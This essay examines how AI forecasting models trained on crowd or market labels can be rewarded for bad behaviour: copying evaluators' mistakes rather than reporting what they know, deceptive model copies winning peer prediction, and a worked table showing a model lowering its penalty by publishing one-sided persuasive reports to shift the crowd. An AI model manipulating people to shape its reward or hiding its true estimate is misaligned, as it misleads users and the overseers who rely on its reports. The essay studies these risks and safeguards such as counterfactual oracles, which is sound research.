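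Training with peer prediction recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost by learning to deceive, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters and no access to the correct answers. It worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The same training hardly changed a model that hadn't first learned to deceive, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo damage, but not that it can teach a model something new.

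When half or more of the four copies were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor rewarded the deceptive ones. A smaller predictor was less susceptible to deception, but its results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasting is probably closer to the last two, since it depends more on facts and judgement than on step-by-step proof.

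The choice of predictor matters too. Correct answers tended to score higher when the predictor had up to a billion parameters, but wrong answers tended to score higher when it had 3 or 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a few questions with known answers. A developer with only unresolvable questions would have to choose a predictor using other questions, and that choice might not carry over.

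### Does success on resolvable questions carry over?

All the accuracy tests described here used questions with checkable answers. The results arguably also apply to questions that will never resolve. Forecasters don't know the answer to either kind when they forecast, so their research and reasoning should be much the same, and a scoring method that makes them work harder on one kind should do so on the other.

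The argument for reciprocal scoring addresses effort but not shared errors. Superforecasters gave AI a lower chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad than domain experts did. Two panels of superforecasters would probably have predicted each other's forecasts almost perfectly. An expert judged against those forecasts would have scored worse for giving a higher probability, although it was closer to what happened. If the question had been unresolvable, reciprocal scoring would have kept rewarding the worse forecast.

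Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a check called shadowing. Alongside each question that will take years to resolve, the organiser asks forecasters to predict the other team's median forecast, which can be scored within days. Once the long-term questions resolve, the organiser can check whether people who predicted the other team's median well also predicted the outcomes well. Karger and colleagues would trust such scores only where using them reduces random variation or bias in the forecasts, or helps to predict things that can be observed.

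Shadowing can show whether the two kinds of skill diverge on questions that resolve in one year or five. It can't show what happens on a question with no outcome, but a developer could look for a trend. If the link between the two skills weakens steadily as questions take longer to resolve, there is little reason to trust the scores on a question about the next century.

Sometimes it is better to make a few of the questions resolve. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only a chance that anyone will check the answer. Suppose a developer wants labels for the effects of ten education policies and can afford a randomised trial of one. If the developer picks it by lottery after the forecasts are in, every forecast has a one-in-ten chance of being scored against a real outcome, so the forecasters should take all ten seriously. This won't work for a risk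 of extinction, or for a policy that nobody could try out.

### Labels for the fusion question

Suppose again that superforecasters put the chance of a fusion plant running for a full year by 2040 at 12%. With reciprocal scoring, the label would also be about 12%. Someone who privately believes 3% but expects the other team to say 12% gets the best score by saying 12%, so the label might hide some of the disagreement. Good evidence for the label would be accurate forecasts by the same teams, scored the same way, about earlier steps, such as when a fusion plant first supplies any electricity.

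A self-resolving market could give a lower number. Suppose everyone starts at 20%, and two people each have a separate piece of evidence that would take them to 12%. The second sees the first's forecast and combines it with their own evidence, which gives 7%. Five such people would take the market to about 1%. That is right only if their evidence really is separate, so a developer needs to know where the forecasters got their information before using the label. Unlike an ordinary market, a self-resolving one can close within weeks, so nobody has to lock up money until 2040.

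The truth serum works only with a fixed list of answers. If a developer asks forecasters whether the plant will run by 2040, everyone who believes the chance is 12% answers no, and the share of yes answers is 0%. The developer would have to offer ranges of probabilities, such as 5% to 20%, and the label would be only as precise as the ranges. Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction to rank language models' answers, which doesn't produce a probability. A developer could train on the highest-ranked forecast, but if most of the models had learned 12% from the same articles, a model that correctly forecast 3% might well rank last.

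In the version of the question where governments increase their fusion budgets tenfold from 2027, the developer should ask about the effect of the increase with everything else unchanged. Otherwise the label will partly reflect the kind of world in which governments would spend that much, such as one where fusion already looks promising. If the superforecasters say 12% without the increase and 20% with it, the 12% can be checked against the outcome in 2040 if governments don't make the increase, but the 8-point difference can never be checked this way. The nearest available check is whether the same people were right about what earlier funding increases achieved, in fusion or similar fields.

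## What does a proxy label give a model an incentive to say and do?

A label recorded when the question is asked doesn't reward a model for influencing the event. Suppose a widely read model forecasts that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money until it does. Training on outcomes would reward the model for a forecast that helped cause the failure. If the label is instead the 10% that a panel of superforecasters gave before the model answered, the reward is the same whether the bank fails or survives. Past outcomes are just as safe, because a forecast can't change an event that has already happened. The problem arises when a developer trains on the outcomes of questions whose forecasts people were reading before the event.

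### Reporting knowledge or predicting opinion

With a fixed label, the model gets the most reward by predicting what people believe, even when it has evidence that they are wrong, as in the filing example.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on answers they give after watching the video.

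This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator reports what the system has inferred about the room, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Suppose a thief has made the camera show a diamond that is gone. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

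When the video shows clearly what happened, both reporters give the same answers, so they score the same in training. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. But if the people supplying the answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies those mistakes.

Crowd forecasts contain many mistakes like this, including the superforecasters' 2.3% chance that an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. A model could have evidence, such as an AI system's scores on practice papers, that made 60% the right forecast.

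| | Penalty against the superforecasters' label | Brier score after AI reached gold |
|---|---|---|
| Report the evidence (60%) | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Predict the superforecasters (2.3%) | 0 | 0.95 |

The human simulator gets a perfect reward for a forecast that turns out to be terrible, because the reward measures how well it predicts what superforecasters would say.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable one, so an honest answer can still be wrong. In their model, the system receives a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, as it would when trained on a proxy label.

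The first result is that every sufficiently capable system will simulate the evaluator if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the system can learn. The crowd's tendency to give distant events probabilities too close to 50% is one such pattern. The second result is that training without evaluator mistakes can still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes on other questions. A developer who trains only on short-term questions that the crowd forecasts well could therefore still get a model that copies the crowd's errors on questions about 2040.

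These proofs cover idealised systems that choose the best possible answer in every situation and give single values rather than probabilities. The closest experiment is the one by Burns and colleagues described earlier, in which adding the teacher's answer to every question nearly eliminated the student's advantage over its teacher.

Training a model to copy the crowd doesn't necessarily erase information it already has. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and others in which researchers found information in models' internal activity about what is true. The paper proposes telling the model during training how good each label's evaluator is, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

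A developer could similarly mark each forecast label as coming from the public, superforecasters or experts. But the model would have to guess how an ideal forecaster differs from all of them. On AI progress, superforecasters were further from the truth than subject experts, so a model that had learned to treat superforecasters as more accurate would move its forecasts in the wrong direction.

Simply rewarding a model for departing from human opinion doesn't work either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding a reporter for answers that are harder to predict. The human simulator can earn this reward by choosing at random among situations a person would consider possible. Similarly, if a forecasting model received a bonus for disagreeing with the crowd, it could earn that bonus by adding random errors to the crowd's forecast.

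### Moving the crowd to match the forecast

If the label is a later market price or crowd forecast, the traders or forecasters who produce it may see the model's answer before the developer records the label. The model can then get a higher reward by persuading them to move toward its answer.

In the fusion question, the model first publishes a forecast and a report explaining it. A month later, the developer records the crowd's forecast and uses it as the label. Without the report, the crowd's forecast would be either 6% or 18%, with equal probability, depending on how people interpret the results from a test reactor.

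Suppose the model's evidence points to 3%. A balanced report would move the crowd a third of the way towards whatever forecast the model publishes, and a one-sided report would move it five-sixths of the way. The penalty is the squared distance between the model's forecast and the label.

| Forecast and report | Crowd a month later | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, with a report that nobody reads | 6% or 18% | 0.0036 |
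| 3%, with a balanced report | 5% or 13% | 0.0052 |
| 3%, with a one-sided report | 3.5% or 5.5% | 0.0003 |
| 30%, with a one-sided report | 26% or 28% | 0.0010 |
| 12%, with a one-sided report | 11% or 13% | 0.0001 |

An honest forecast with a balanced report scores worst. A forecast of 30%, which the model's evidence contradicts, scores much better if the report is persuasive enough. The model scores best by publishing 12%, the average the crowd would reach anyway, and persuading people to ignore the test results.

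Write w for the share of the distance that the crowd moves, f for the model's forecast, and c for the forecast that the crowd would have made without it. Then

average penalty = (1 − w)² × [(f − average of c)² + variance of c]

The penalty formula doesn't include the event's true probability. The model can lower its penalty by agreeing with the crowd or by moving the crowd's forecast toward its own. It can do the latter without planning to, because if persuasive reports happen to get higher rewards, training makes them more common. A model that can trade could also move a thinly traded market directly, as human traders sometimes do.

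The size of this effect depends on w, which nobody has measured well. Spiro's study of the Metaculus crowd implies a w of about 0.02, but that estimate is too uncertain and too old to show how far AI forecasts move people now. The training experiments described earlier used prices and outcomes that already existed, so they didn't test what a model learns when it can influence its own label.

### When a forecast changes the event

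Researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it. The forecast in the two-step example changes people's opinions, but forecasts can also change events.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan. The prediction determines the interest rate, which affects the customer's finances. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo showed in 2003 that a formula for pricing financial options became accurate because traders used it.

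A published forecast is correct if it matches the event's probability after people have reacted to it. Suppose publishing a forecast f makes a bank's chance of failing 20% + 0.6 × f. Then the only correct forecast is 50%, because 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%.

Training on outcomes doesn't lead the model to forecast 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the model publishes 100%, the bank fails 80% of the time and the expected score improves to 0.20. Publishing 0% also gives 0.20. Extreme forecasts make the outcome more certain, which lowers the expected score by more than the forecast's error raises it. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule when forecasts don't affect events, but here it rewards the model for being wrong by 20 points.

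Training on the superforecasters' 10% removes this reward, but it doesn't make the published forecast correct. If the model publishes 10%, the chance of failure becomes 26%.

Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. A wave happens if and only if there is no distancing. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave, and any other forecast allows it.

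Their solution is to give a separate forecast for each response. The chance of a wave is 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and both numbers stay correct after people read them. This requires that the forecast affects the wave only through distancing and that nothing else influences both distancing and the wave. The mask-mandate example in the previous section fails the second condition, because severe waves cause both mandates and deaths.

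Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward the wrong forecast after this change. One of their solutions is to score the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, leaving out the randomness of the outcome. For example, if two independent events have the same probability p, then (f − o₁)(f − o₂) averages exactly (f − p)², where f is the forecast and o₁ and o₂ are the outcomes. For the bank, the average penalty is 0 at 50% and 0.04 at 100%, so the correct forecast scores best. But the developer needs at least two similar banks, with the same forecast published about both.

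Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them. Accurate here means that statistical tests can't tell the real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the forecast probabilities, so the result is consistent with the Covid example. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49% and 51%, and there is a wave after every 49% forecast and none after any 51% forecast. Waves then happen half the time, and a test that groups forecasts near 50% finds nothing wrong, but the government learns almost nothing from the forecasts. Perdomo also shows that predictions that are accurate in this sense are often undesirable.

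### Hiding the forecast from the people who supply the label

The simplest way to stop a model from influencing its label is to collect the label from people who haven't seen the model's answer. In the two-step example, this sets w to zero, so a persuasive report gets no extra reward. A developer who uses prices downloaded before training starts gets this protection without extra work.

Preventing the model's answer from influencing the label has a bigger drawback when the label comes later. If the label is the crowd's forecast from a month later, the developer has to keep the answer private for that month, when it would be most useful. Even then, as with herding, the people who supply the label may have asked another copy of the model.

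Choosing between models can also favor influence. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model by how closely they match later crowd forecasts, and one version has many more readers. That version will tend to match better because it has moved the crowd further toward its own forecasts, even if no single answer was rewarded for persuasion.

Hiding the forecast does nothing about the first cost, because the model still earns the most by predicting the crowd's average.

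### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a stricter design for question-answering oracles. In their counterfactual oracle, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. When there is no erasure, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward for it:

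reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it can't increase its reward by influencing people. It therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram in which the real state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

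Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction.

The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its answers, but its error on published predictions didn't fall to zero. For a company that would earn 6 on its own, it predicted 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Over all 26 companies, this formula implies a typical error of about 4.4. A network trained on published predictions could have been exactly right for the same company by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but much of that profit would have come from the prediction itself.

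The experiment shows that a network trained this way learns to predict an undisturbed world. It doesn't show the design prevents manipulation, because the network could output only a number and had no way to deceive anyone. The case for safety depends on the argument about rewards, which assumes the oracle can't interfere with the automatic scoring.

Error in a published forecast can be useful when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want forecasts that prove false because someone acts on them. In the Covid example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast a wave, the government would order distancing, and the wave wouldn't happen.

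The design is slow because the oracle learns only when its answer is erased. If one answer in 20 is erased, collecting the 5,120 training examples used in *Future-as-Label* would take 102,400 questions. The design also needs questions whose answers somebody can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because people would read that answer and the first oracle might anticipate its effect. If many copies of a model answer the public's questions, erasing one copy's answer achieves little.

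A developer could score the model against a forecast from a crowd that hasn't seen the model's answer, instead of against the outcome. The model would then get its score on a question about 2040 within weeks, and it would gain nothing from persuasion, but it would go back to predicting the crowd's opinion.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. A forecast in whole percentages from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, so it leaves far less room for persuasion than a written report. But forecasting a high probability that a bank will fail can still start a run on it.

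### Treating human statements as evidence

In all of these designs, the model still copies people whenever people supply the label. The Scientist AI proposal, introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), avoids this by not using human statements as answers to copy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version.

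The training data would record most human statements as communication acts, noting who claimed what and when. For the fusion question, it would record that a superforecaster panel gave a median forecast of 12% in 2026. The statement that a plant will run for a full year by 2040 is separate, and its truth value is unknown. The system estimates that statement's probability from all the evidence, including the panel's forecast.

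Suppose the engineering evidence alone puts the chance at 3%. Suppose also that such panels have given forecasts of around 12% to 30% of the events that happened and 20% of those that didn't. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.03 × 0.3) / (0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 4.4%

The system would answer 4.4% if asked whether the plant will run and 12% if asked what the panel would say. A model trained to match the label would answer 12% to both questions.

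The difficulty is teaching the system what "true" means for claims that nobody has checked. Bengio and colleagues require it to consider whether each claim's truth helps explain why somebody made it. They expect this to work because one fact can explain many statements. If twenty people report that a bridge is closed, the simplest explanation is that it is closed.

This argument is weaker for forecasts, because nothing that happens in 2040 can cause a statement made in 2026. The forecasters' statements and the outcome are connected only through facts that exist today, such as how well current reactors work. The system has to learn from past events how such facts lead to later ones, and Bengio and colleagues assume that these causal relationships don't change. But the system could also use past questions to learn that superforecasters underestimate AI progress, and adjust for this when it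 uses their next forecast on the subject.

To deal with influence, the proposal also keeps the training data fixed and allows no reward to depend on what happens after people read the system's answers. Developers can't choose between versions by their accuracy after release either. Later crowd forecasts can go into the next system's training data, where the earlier system's published forecast can be part of the explanation for them.

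When publishing a forecast would change the event, a separate program looks for a forecast that would still be correct once published, which is 50% in the bank example. If several forecasts qualify, the program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one less likely to cause harm.

So far, all of this is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for converting text into communication acts but don't provide a method. Their theorem that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system depends on conditions they support with informal arguments. They also don't want to start from an existing language model, so a developer can't get the proposed system by adding a training step to one.

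Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to the Scientist AI, the design proposed by Bengio and colleagues. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting knowledge. The system must state the claims it relies on and give each a probability, but it could still contain information that it can't put into words.

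A developer can try the central idea on an ordinary language model by matching each question's wording to its type of label. Questions with crowd labels would ask what superforecasters would say, and questions with outcome labels would ask whether the event will happen. The developer would then use the second wording for questions about 2040. The model might learn to treat the two wordings as the same question, but the developer can check this by asking both versions of resolved questions left out of training. Where the crowd was badly wrong, a model that distinguishes the wordings should give answers closer to the outcomes under the second wording than under the first.
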